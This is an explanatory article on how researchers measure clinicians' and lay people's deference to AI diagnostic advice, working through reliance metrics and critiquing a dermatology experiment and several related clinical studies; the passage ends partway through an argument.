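# Deference to AI diagnostic advice: how it is measured in clinicians and lay people

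## How an experiment observes someone following AI advice

Deference to AI diagnostic advice is the tendency to follow an AI model's diagnostic recommendation whether or not it is correct. It can occur wherever a model suggests a diagnosis and a human decides, such as when a doctor looks at a photograph of a rash that a patient has sent in, or someone at home checks a mole with a phone. Diagnostic models make mistakes, so researchers want to know how often people take the advice, and above all whether they take it when it is wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving AI advice on skin images to 623 lay people (people without medical training) and 153 primary care physicians (PCPs), the general doctors whom patients usually see first.

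### Two answers to the same case

An experiment of this kind starts with cases for which the researchers already have an answer, called the reference diagnosis. It may come from a biopsy or from a panel of experts, which leaves more room for doubt. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked veterinary radiologists to look for abnormalities in X-rays of dogs, and counted a finding as present when at least half of 10 to 13 experts had marked it. The researchers had deliberately picked contentious images, and the experts agreed only weakly with one another, so a good radiologist might well defend some of the answers that the researchers scored as errors.

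A case is AI-right if the AI's diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis and AI-wrong if it does not. Participants do not know which kind they are looking at. AI-wrong cases provide most of the information about deference, because on an AI-right case a participant who copies the AI gives the same answer as one who recognises the disease.

A participant's final answer alone doesn't show whether the AI influenced her, even when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI labels a harmless mole as melanoma, and the participant answers melanoma. She may have changed her mind after seeing the label, or she may have already thought it was melanoma and would have made the same mistake without the AI.

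Researchers usually ask the person to answer twice, in an arrangement called a judge-advisor system. The person makes a first prediction, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and found a procedure of this kind in 20 of them. Researchers can also use the first answer to measure how well the person would have done alone, as a baseline for judging what the person and the AI achieve together (*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, 2024).

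For a question with two possible answers, the main combinations read like this:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What the two answers show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person adopted right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected right advice (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person adopted wrong advice (over-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rejected wrong advice |
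| Right | Right | Right | No visible influence: person and AI agreed from the start |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No visible influence: person and AI shared the error |

In the two remaining combinations, which are rarer, the person abandons an answer that the AI shared. Researchers disagree about how to score cases where the person and the AI make the same error. An older convention counts these as over-reliance because the final answer matches wrong advice. According to Raees and Papangelis, a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 leaves them unclassified because nobody can tell whether the advice affected the answer.

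In open-ended diagnosis, a doctor can name any of several hundred diseases, so her first answer and the AI's can differ and both be wrong. If she then switches to the AI's answer, she has followed the AI, but her accuracy has not changed. Researchers can detect this by counting switches (the cases in which the person moves to the AI's answer), but not by counting correct answers.

### Deference, automation bias, algorithm aversion and trust

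Xu and colleagues use "deference" to describe a pattern of behaviour, without making a claim about its cause. "Automation bias" does imply a cause, because it means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in software that supports clinical decisions. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues. It covers commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong instruction from the machine, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it.

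A radiologist whose software flags abnormalities can make errors of omission or commission. In the dermatology experiment, the AI names a diagnosis for every image, so following wrong advice is always an error of commission. It is not proof of automation bias, because some images mislead even people who study them hard, and a participant may check the AI's answer carefully and still agree with it. Researchers therefore need evidence of how carefully participants checked the advice.

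Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which a person discounts advice because a machine gave it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that it may make experts in particular reluctant to use AI advice. Here too, the behaviour alone does not establish the cause, since a doctor may reject a recommendation because she can see that it is wrong. To isolate aversion, an experiment could tell some people that the advice came from a machine and others that the same advice came from a colleague. The dermatology experiment has no such comparison, so it can count rejections of correct advice but cannot show whether a dislike of machines caused them.

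Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* that trust and reliance should be kept separate. Trust is an attitude, which people can report in a questionnaire, while reliance is behavior, which researchers can observe by checking whether a person follows the advice. They point to two earlier experiments that both claimed to measure trust, although one calculated how often people followed the machine's advice and the other used a survey. They also cite older work by Dzindolet and colleagues, whose participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but then relied on all of them about equally. People may also accept advice despite reservations about the system, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes.

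*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system with how often they agreed with its advice, and found a correlation of 0.425. The questionnaire therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement, which is too little for a survey to replace a count of decisions.

Xu and colleagues collected both diagnoses and ratings of trust. Participants rated four statements on a seven-point scale, two expressing trust (such as that the AI system is reliable) and two expressing wariness (such as that they were suspicious of its output). The statements derive from a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested that questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that trust and distrust behaved as two separate attitudes.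 The dermatology experiment treats the ratings as a single variable, but this weakness has little effect on its measures of deference, because the ratings are only a background variable and deference is measured from the diagnoses.

### The dermatology experiment

"Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people" appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026. Its preprint, from December 2025, describes the procedure in detail and reports 776 participants, who were lay people and PCPs. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the number of participants as nearly 800, which is consistent with the preprint. Zewe's MIT News article on the published study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes the same two tasks and four forms of advice as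 the preprint.

In Study 1, lay people judged whether images showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The researchers recruited them through Facebook groups and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, between 20 March and 1 May 2024. Each participant completed a short tutorial on recognising melanoma, with practice questions, and then judged 12 images from a pool of 82. The pool held equal numbers of melanomas and nevi, and of light and dark skin. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on 10 of the 12, an accuracy of 83.3%. Participants' answers on the two images where the AI was wrong later determine who counts as deferential.

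The PCPs had a much harder task in Study 2. For each of 12 images, they typed their three most likely diagnoses, using an auto-complete function that drew on a list of 445 skin diseases. Two members of the research team with medical expertise scored the entries for top-1 accuracy (whether the first diagnosis was correct) and top-3 accuracy (whether any of the three was correct). The PCPs had between 1 and 25 years of practice, with an average of six. The researchers recruited them through hospitals and online networks for clinicians between 10 June and 3 September 2024.

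Four conditions dominated the images in Study 2: atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself), Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system that shows in the skin). Earlier work had found that doctors diagnose these four less well on dark skin. Each PCP saw eight images of them with a right AI prediction, two with a wrong one, and two images of other conditions on which the AI might be either. The expected tally was 9.5 right and 2.5 wrong, or 79.2%. (The preprint gives the size of the image pool as 182, but its own breakdown by disease adds up to 282.)

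The researchers chose those accuracy figures. In Study 1, the 83.3% figure is close to the classifier's balanced accuracy in testing, which was 85% (the average of its hit rates for the two diagnoses). In Study 2, the classifier scored only 47.8% on the four main diseases, and a companion model for the 30 other conditions scored 14.1%, but the researchers selected images so that the PCPs saw a far more reliable assistant. That makes sense for an experiment about people rather than classifiers, but it leaves open how doctors would treat an AI that was wrong half the time.

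The lay people and the PCPs did different tasks, so a difference between them could come from either the task or their training. The researchers therefore also gave the Study 2 task to 320 medical students, so that they could compare students and PCPs, who differ in experience, on the same task.

Each participant received one of four forms of advice throughout:

- The basic form showed the AI's predicted diagnosis and its confidence in that prediction.
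- The heat map, which a technique called GradCAM produces, coloured the regions of the image that had contributed most to the prediction.
- The similar-image form, or content-based image retrieval (CBIR), showed three training images with the same label as the prediction. The software picked images that the model represented internally in a similar way, two with the patient's skin tone and one with the opposite tone.
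- The text form gave reasons for the prediction in a few bullet points, which GPT-4V, a model from OpenAI that handles both images and text, had written.

The separate classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers gave GPT-4V the image and the classifier's label and told it to explain the label. For lay people, they asked for short reasons under the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time. They told the model to list only the criteria it was certain of and to say nothing else. When the label was wrong, GPT-4V therefore argued for a wrong diagnosis and had no opportunity to disagree. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that the wording of the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. This differs from a patient showing the same photograph to a chatbot, because a chatbot that forms its own view can hedge or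 ask for more information. The researchers also collected their data in 2024, and they warn that more advanced models might produce different effects.

The last design choice is whether participants see the AI's advice before or after giving their own first answer. Fogliato and colleagues compared a one-step workflow, in which radiologists see the X-ray and the AI's findings together, with a two-step workflow, in which they give a provisional answer before seeing the findings. Xu and colleagues later made the same comparison, calling the two arms AI-first and human-first, but asked for two answers in both arms to keep effort equal. As a result, "round 2" means different things in the two arms.

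| Arm | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-first | The participant sees only the image and answers | The AI's advice appears and the participant answers again |
| AI-first | The participant sees the image and the AI's advice together and answers | The advice disappears and the participant reconsiders the answer |

In the human-first arm, the change between rounds combines the effect of the advice with any effect of looking at the image a second time. The experiment cannot separate the two because no group looked twice without AI. In the AI-first arm, the advice already influences the round 1 answer, and round 2 shows how much of that influence remains after the advice is removed from the screen. A switch from one's own answer to the AI's is therefore visible only in the human-first arm.

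The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight conditions, which combined four forms of advice with two orders. An even split would put about 78 lay people but only about 19 PCPs in each condition, which makes comparisons between single conditions much less reliable for the PCPs.

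## Counting the decisions in which users follow the AI

The simplest way to measure deference is to count how often people end up with the AI's answer. Researchers call this the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers

A doctor and an AI model will agree on most easy cases anyway, so researchers have to subtract the agreement that would have occurred without the advice.

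Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 clinicians to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. Three were professors of otology (the medicine of the ear) and ten were residents (doctors in specialist training), five senior and five junior. They classified each image as chronic otitis media (here, a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, this time while they could see the AI's answer. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images.

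Of the 1,300 first diagnoses, 801 (61.6%) matched the AI's before the clinicians saw its advice. In the second session, about 89% matched. The advice can therefore account for roughly 27 percentage points of that agreement.

The baseline is harder to establish when people answer each case only once. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive-care clinicians the records of four real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians decided whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged each patient's intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They decided the first case without AI and the other three with an AI recommendation, presented differently each time.

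The clinicians made the AI's choice about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 33% of the time when they didn't, so agreement was only 9 points above the baseline. Even that difference is uncertain, because the baseline comes from 24 decisions. Eight of them matched the AI's choice, and two more matches would have closed the gap. The researchers had also picked patients for whom the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done, which probably lowered both figures.

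The clinicians thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could compare their agreement with the AI to their reasoning. Of the 72 decisions made with the AI, the researchers classed 45 as unaffected by it and 12 as fully changed to match it. An agreement rate of 42% corresponds to about 30 decisions, so most of the matches did not come from a clinician deferring to the AI.

The agreement rate can also miss some of the advice's influence. Half of the clinicians in the sepsis study followed parts of the advice and not others. One agreed with giving a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours, which is a disagreement under a strict count of matching decisions. Researchers also can't judge whether these decisions were good, because nobody knows what the right treatment would have been.

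### The switch rate

If researchers have recorded a first answer, they can set aside the cases in which the user agreed with the AI from the start and look at the rest:

switch rate = cases in which the user moved to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's

In the ear study, the clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, a switch rate of 79.2%. In the other 104 they usually kept their first diagnosis, but in 14 they chose one that neither they nor the AI had given.

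| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50 (65.8%) | 157 (84.0%) | 188 (79.7%) | 395 (79.2%) |
| Right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Right after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 31.7% |

Switch rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch rate in one place as a percentage of decisions and in another as a share of initial disagreements. If Yi and colleagues had divided their 395 switches by all 1,300 assessments, they would have reported 30.4%.

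The three-month gap between the first and second diagnoses adds some noise. In 33 cases, about 4% of those where the clinician's first diagnosis and the AI's were both right, the clinician's second diagnosis was wrong. Yi and colleagues attribute these reversals to clinicians' own inconsistency. Clinicians were probably less consistent on images they had misread, and the residents had trained for another three months, so some of the 395 switches would have happened without any AI.

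### When a high switch rate is sensible

The AI in the ear study was much more accurate than the clinicians, so the clinicians were wrong in most disagreements. The switch rate of 79.2% therefore does not necessarily show blind deference.

For a question with two possible answers, this is easy to calculate. Call the person's accuracy h and the AI's accuracy a, and suppose that their errors are independent. The two disagree only when exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is:

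a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The professors were right 78.7% of the time without help. With an AI that is 95% accurate, the formula gives an 84% chance that the AI is right when it disagrees with a professor. For the junior residents, who were right 54.4% of the time, the chance is 94%. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the chance is 50%, and accuracy alone would no longer justify switching four times in five.

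The formula comes fairly close, even though the ear task had three possible answers and the errors were surely not independent. The published counts and the AI's 95% accuracy imply that the AI was right in 80% to 82% of its disagreements with professors and 89% to 93% of its disagreements with junior residents.

In fact, the clinicians as a group switched too rarely to get the most right answers. Their final diagnosis was right in 412 of the 499 disagreements, or 82.6%. If they had accepted the AI's answer every time, about 89% would have been right. (Even that is not the best possible use of advice, which, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* explains, combines what the person knows with what the AI's recommendation adds.)

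This result depends on the test images. Yi and colleagues kept only images that two experts had agreed on, which probably removed the hardest ones, and all the test images came from the same hospital as the AI's training images. A clinician who learned from this test to accept nearly all of the AI's advice could do badly with the same software elsewhere.

The professors accepted the AI's answer 14 percentage points less often than the junior residents did, but the calculation also shows that they had more reason to refuse it. The AI was wrong in about 19% of the professors' disagreements with it, against 7% to 11% of the junior residents'. When a clinician's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, the professors accepted the correction about 78% of the time and the junior residents 82% to 85% of the time. The mix of cases therefore accounts for roughly half or more of the 14-point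 gap. The rest could easily be chance rather than stubbornness, because there were only three professors, all from one hospital.

### Sorting decisions into help and harm

The switch rate doesn't separate good switches from bad ones. For that, researchers need a count for each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) published these counts in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. They studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists, four of them experts in the condition, watched videos with and without AI assistance and judged whether the videos showed neoplasia (cancer or its early stages). Pathologists had confirmed the true diagnosis in every case. The last two columns of the table give the labels from the older convention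 and from Schemmer and colleagues' 2023 scheme.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Decisions | Effect on accuracy | Older convention | 2023 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 86 | Help | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 154 | None | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Harm | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
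| Right | Wrong | Right | 50 | None | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 629 | None | Appropriate reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 79 | None | Over-reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | Harm, against the advice | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 5 | Help, against the advice | Appropriate reliance | Left out |

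The first four rows show the 310 decisions in which the endoscopists initially disagreed with the AI. They switched to its answer in 106 of these (34.2%), correcting an error in 86 and introducing one in 20. Their overall agreement rate was much higher, at 78.7%, but 70.0% of their answers without AI already matched its prediction.

The endoscopists missed chances to correct an error more often than they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The AI was right in 880 decisions, and the endoscopists' final answer was wrong in 165 of them. Roser and colleagues report this as correct advice disregarded in 16% of all decisions. That figure understates the problem, because in most decisions the endoscopist's first answer was already right and the advice could not improve it. In the 240 decisions in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the endoscopists kept their wrong answer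 154 times (64%).

Over-reliance varies even more with the method of counting. All of these percentages come from the same endoscopists watching the same videos:

| What researchers count | What they divide it by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one | All 1,034 decisions | 1.9% |
| The same 20 switches | The 310 initial disagreements | 6.5% |
| The same 20 switches | The 122 decisions in which the answer went from right to wrong or wrong to right | 16.4% |
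| The same 20 switches | The 70 right first answers that the AI contradicted | 28.6% |
| 99 final answers that shared the AI's error | The 154 decisions in which the AI was wrong | 64.3% |

The 28.6% is the most useful of these figures for judging how easily wrong advice displaces a right answer, because it covers only decisions in which the endoscopist was right at first and the advice was wrong. The 64.3% follows the older convention, and the endoscopists had already made 79 of its 99 errors before they saw any advice.

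In the Barrett's study, endoscopists changed 31 of their 710 initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, or 4.4%. The abstract gives this share as 9%, but that figure is the share of all 122 changes (11) in which an endoscopist abandoned a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

Roser and colleagues attribute the disregarded advice to algorithm aversion, but the counts alone can't confirm this. When interviewed afterwards, many endoscopists couldn't give a specific reason for overruling the AI and said it "did not feel right".

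The display may also have affected endoscopists' decisions. The AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay that was sometimes steady and sometimes flickered. The overlay was steady in 82.2% of successful corrections but only 37.5% of changes from right to wrong. Endoscopists may have read flickering as a sign that the AI was uncertain, although the researchers did not vary it experimentally.

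### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, reduced the table to two rates. Relative AI reliance measures how often people accept a correction when they need one, and relative self-reliance measures how often they hold on to a right answer when the AI contradicts it:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the user corrected by following right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

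relative self-reliance = right first answers that the user kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

For the Barrett's study, the two formulas give 86 ÷ 240 = 35.8% and 50 ÷ 70 = 71.4%. Both leave out every decision in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's. This excludes cases in which a person first makes the same error as the AI and then finds the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues regard these cases as a product of collaboration and do not count them as reliance.

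The two rates need to be read together. Someone who always accepts advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never accepts it scores the reverse. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad and accepts 30% of it at random scores 30% and 70%. The two scores add up to 100% for anyone who accepts advice blindly at a fixed rate, so only the amount above 100% shows an ability to tell good advice from bad. An equivalent method is to compare how often people accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice.

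| | AI's accuracy in the test | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear endoscopy | 95% | about 85% | 68–72% | about 55 points |
| Barrett's oesophagus | 85% | 35.8% | 71.4% | 7 points |
| Hotel reviews, advice only | 50% | 29.6% | 71.9% | 1.5 points |
| Hotel reviews, advice with explanation | 50% | 38.9% | 69.5% | 8 points |

Schemmer and colleagues tried out their measures in an experiment with hotel reviews. They recruited 200 people online and asked them to decide whether the reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw the words that had influenced it most.

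Participants who saw only the AI's answer accepted 29.6% of the right advice that could have corrected them and 28.1% of the wrong advice that could have misled them. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the rejection of the other 71.9% of wrong advice as evidence that participants could recognise it, but the similar acceptance rates suggest that they were reluctant to change their minds whether or not the AI was right. The highlighted words raised acceptance of right advice to 38.9%, a result at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), with no clear change in relative self-reliance.

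The clinicians in the ear study did far better at telling right advice from wrong. Yi and colleagues don't report either rate, but their counts put both within the narrow ranges in the table. The estimate of relative self-reliance is still uncertain, because the AI was wrong on only five images. Thirteen clinicians looked at each image, and in total they gave between 41 and 46 right first answers that the AI then contradicted. Five different images might have given a very different result.

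Pooled rates like these also hide differences between people. A relative self-reliance of 70% could mean that everyone gives in to wrong advice about 30% of the time, or that 30% of people always give in and the rest never do. To tell these apart, researchers have to classify people as well as decisions, as Xu and colleagues do in the dermatology experiment.

### Weight of advice for numerical judgements

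A switch is all or nothing, which suits a choice between diseases. If a doctor is estimating a number, such as a patient's risk of cancer, she can move part of the way towards the AI's figure. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose a doctor first estimates the risk at 20%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and the doctor settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her first estimate, 0.5 that she averaged the two, and 1 that she adopted the AI's.

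The formula is undefined when the doctor's first estimate equals the AI's, and it becomes erratic when the two are close, because a small change in her estimate then produces a large weight. It also ignores the direction of movement, because it uses absolute values, so a doctor who reacts to the AI by lowering her estimate from 20% to 10% also scores 0.25. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give the highest scores to the people who moved least. Only one of the 22 experiments in their review used the measure, probably because most of the others asked people to choose between categories.

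### Asking people whether they would switch

Some researchers ask participants whether the AI would change their mind, instead of having them answer again. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders to 12 radiographers with extra training in writing diagnostic reports. Each radiographer gave a diagnosis for 18 examinations, saw the AI's heat maps and its verdict of normal or abnormal, and then said whether this feedback would change their decision. Of the 216 responses, 2 were yes, 35 were maybe and 179 were no.

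The switch rate of about 1% may understate the AI's influence on the radiographers, because the 216 responses include every case in which they had no reason to change. The radiographers fully agreed with the AI's verdict 147 times, partly agreed 46 times and fully disagreed 23 times. If both yes answers came from full disagreements, the rate among those would be 2 in 23, or about 9%.

Even 9% is far below the 34.2% in the Barrett's study and the 79.2% in the ear study, where researchers compared actual answers. Part of the difference may come from the question, since experts may not like to say that a machine would change their minds, and they can answer "maybe" to avoid deciding. The tasks, software and clinicians also differed, so the difference between these results doesn't measure how far clinicians' predictions are from their behaviour. Measuring that would require asking the same people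 to predict whether they would switch and then to diagnose the case again.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiographers changed their minds 19.3% of the time after a normal-or-abnormal verdict from the AI, and students did so 32.7% of the time. The near-zero figure is therefore not typical of all radiographers either.

Rainey and colleagues also had no independent diagnosis for their X-rays and used the radiographers' majority opinion as the right answer. Whenever the AI disagreed with the majority, the researchers had to score the AI as wrong, even if it had found a fracture that most of the radiographers missed. Their results therefore cannot show whether the radiographers were right to keep their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed.

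## The deferential proportion: classifying people by their answers when the AI is wrong

Xu and colleagues classify people with a simple rule. A participant is deferential if she has no correct final answer on any AI-wrong case, and non-deferential if she has at least one. The deferential proportion follows directly:

deferential proportion = participants with no correct final answer on any AI-wrong case ÷ all participants

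Each lay person is therefore classified by two answers, and each PCP by two, three or occasionally four, depending on which images the PCP happened to be shown.

### Deferential does not mean fully compliant

In a figure caption, Xu and colleagues describe deferential participants as "fully compliant with AI suggestions", but their rule is looser because it ignores the AI-right cases. A lay person who rejected the AI's answer on five of the ten AI-right images and accepted it on both AI-wrong images would count as deferential, despite agreeing with the AI on only 7 of 12 images. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on every image except one of the AI-wrong ones would count as non-deferential, despite agreeing with it on 11 of 12.

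Among lay people, the deferential group did comply more than the rest. Their accuracy after seeing the advice was about 75%, or 9 of the 12 images. By definition, they got both AI-wrong images wrong, so their nine correct answers were all on the ten AI-right images. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, their wrong answers on the two AI-wrong images matched the AI's, so they agreed with the AI on about 11 images. The non-deferential group's accuracy was about 76%, or 9.2 images, including at least one AI-wrong image. They therefore agreed with the AI on at most 8.2 AI-right images and one AI-wrong image, or 9.2 in total.

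The PCPs' results look very different. A PCP who always listed the AI's diagnosis first would have matched its accuracy of about 79%. With the AI's help, the PCPs averaged 33%, and the deferential ones did slightly worse than the others. So even the deferential PCPs must have left most of the AI's correct diagnoses out of first place.

People who reject the AI's wrong advice could still count as deferential, because a wrong free-text diagnosis need not be the one the AI gave. If the AI labels a Lyme disease rash as pityriasis rosea and a doctor types "ringworm", she has rejected the advice and is also wrong. If she does this on every image the AI gets wrong, she counts as deferential.

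### The proportion depends on the number of AI-wrong cases

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a person gives the AI's wrong answer with probability f whenever the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in k cases and the person's answers are independent, the probability that they give the wrong answer in all k cases, and so count as deferential, is f^k.

| Chance of following wrong advice on each case | 2 AI-wrong cases | 3 cases | 5 cases | 10 cases |
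|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

If everyone in a group follows wrong advice 70% of the time, the same group would have a deferential proportion of 49% in an experiment with two AI-wrong cases and 17% in one with five, so researchers cannot compare proportions from experiments with different numbers of AI-wrong cases.

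The formula also assumes that the cases are equally difficult. If everyone gets one image wrong and 40% get the other wrong, the average is still 70%, but only 40% get both wrong. Two experiments with the same number of cases where the AI is wrong can therefore give different proportions.

The same problem arises within Study 2. A PCP with a 70% chance of being wrong on each image the AI gets wrong has a 49% chance of counting as deferential if she sees two such images, and a 24% chance if she sees four. Every lay person in Study 1 saw exactly two, so comparisons within that study, such as between forms of advice or between the AI-first and human-first arms, at least hold the number of cases constant.

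The deferential proportion can help show whether everyone sometimes follows wrong advice or some people always do, but only if researchers compare it with the group's overall error rate on cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose that rate is 30%. If everyone follows the wrong advice at random 30% of the time, about 9% of people will be wrong on both of two cases. If 30% of people always follow it and the rest never do, 30% will be wrong on both.

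### Some people who ignore the AI still count as deferential

The rule uses only final answers, so it can't distinguish a person who made an error by following the AI from one who would have made it alone. For example, if every participant ignored the AI and had accuracy h, each would still have a (1 − h)² chance of being wrong on both of two cases where the AI was wrong.

The lay people were right 69.7% of the time before they saw any advice. At that accuracy, about 9% of people who ignored the AI would count as deferential. The PCPs' unaided top-1 accuracy was only 11.5%, so about 78% of them would count as deferential even if none had looked at the advice. If a correct diagnosis anywhere in the doctor's top three counts as right, unaided accuracy rises to 16.1% and the figure is still 70%.

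These illustrative calculations assume that each answer is independent and that AI-wrong images are as difficult as the others. The second assumption may be false, since a photograph that misleads a classifier may well mislead a person too. If lay people were right on only half of the AI-wrong images, the share who counted as deferential by chance would rise from 9% to 25%. Some PCPs would have seen a third or fourth AI-wrong image, giving them another chance to avoid being classified as deferential. Allowing for the expected mix of image counts lowers the PCP figure from 78% to about 74%.

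The averages that Xu and colleagues report imply how many participants actually counted as deferential in the human-first arm. Lay people as a whole began with an accuracy of 69.7%, the deferential group with 65.8% and the non-deferential group with 72.5%. The two groups average out to 69.7% only if about 42% of lay people were deferential. For the PCPs, the gains in accuracy give an estimate. Deferential PCPs gained 23.5 percentage points after seeing the advice, non-deferential PCPs gained 11.7 and all PCPs together gained 21.5, which implies that roughly 83% were deferential. (The same method applied to the lay people's gains again gives 42%.)

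| | Deferential proportion if everyone ignored the AI | Deferential proportion implied by the results |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, melanoma or mole | 9%, or 25% if they were right on half of the AI-wrong images | about 42% |
| PCPs, free-text diagnosis | 74–78% | about 83% |

At face value, the PCPs were twice as deferential as the lay people, which is the opposite of what Xu and colleagues conclude. But the difficulty of the PCPs' task can explain nearly all of their high proportion, so for them the label mostly reflects that they found the images hard. The label is somewhat informative about the lay people, since their 42% is well above either estimate of what chance would produce.

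The trust questionnaire offers a rough check on the "deferential" label. If the label measures a tendency to follow the AI, people who trust the AI more should receive it more often. Among lay people, each extra point of trust was associated with a 2.8 percentage point increase in the chance of being labeled deferential (p < 0.001). Among PCPs, the increase was 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 1.8), which is compatible with no relationship. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after the diagnoses, so some may have based their trust ratings on how often they had just agreed with the AI.

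The comparison between primary care physicians and medical students uses the same label. Both groups did the same task, but the comparison doesn't control for how well each would have done without the AI.

### Did deferential participants start out less accurate?

Deferential lay participants started at 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the other lay group. After adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics, the gap was 8.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 11.4). The main text of the preprint gives the interval as 7.4 to 11.1, but the supplementary results report that interval for a different estimate, the deferential group's gain from the advice. Deferential PCPs also started behind the other PCPs, by 19.4 points (interval 7.9 to 31.0).

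Xu and colleagues infer that the users who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. In Zewe's article, Xu repeats the point and argues that how a recommendation is presented therefore matters as much as whether it is correct.

The comparison is flawed, though, because first-round accuracy includes the first answers on the AI-wrong images, and the final answers on those same images determine who is deferential. People often keep their first answer, so the rule tends to put people who began with wrong answers on those images into the deferential group. This lowers the group's first-round accuracy.

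To see how large the effect can be, suppose that every lay person has a 70% chance of being right on any image and that nobody changes an answer after seeing the advice.

- Deferential participants have both AI-wrong images wrong. On the other ten they average 7 right answers, so their first-round accuracy is 7 ÷ 12, or 58%.
- Non-deferential participants also average 7 right answers on the AI-right images. They have at least one AI-wrong image right, and the average is 1.54. Their first-round accuracy is 8.54 ÷ 12, or 71%.

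The gap is 13 points, even though nobody in the example is more skilled than anyone else and nobody defers to the AI.

Real participants did change their answers, which weakens the link between first and final answers. A more realistic calculation can use the experiment's results, in which about 42% of lay people were deferential and lay accuracy on the images the AI got wrong fell by about 17 points after the advice appeared. Suppose again that everyone is equally skilled, and that nobody who starts with the same wrong answer as the AI later abandons it.

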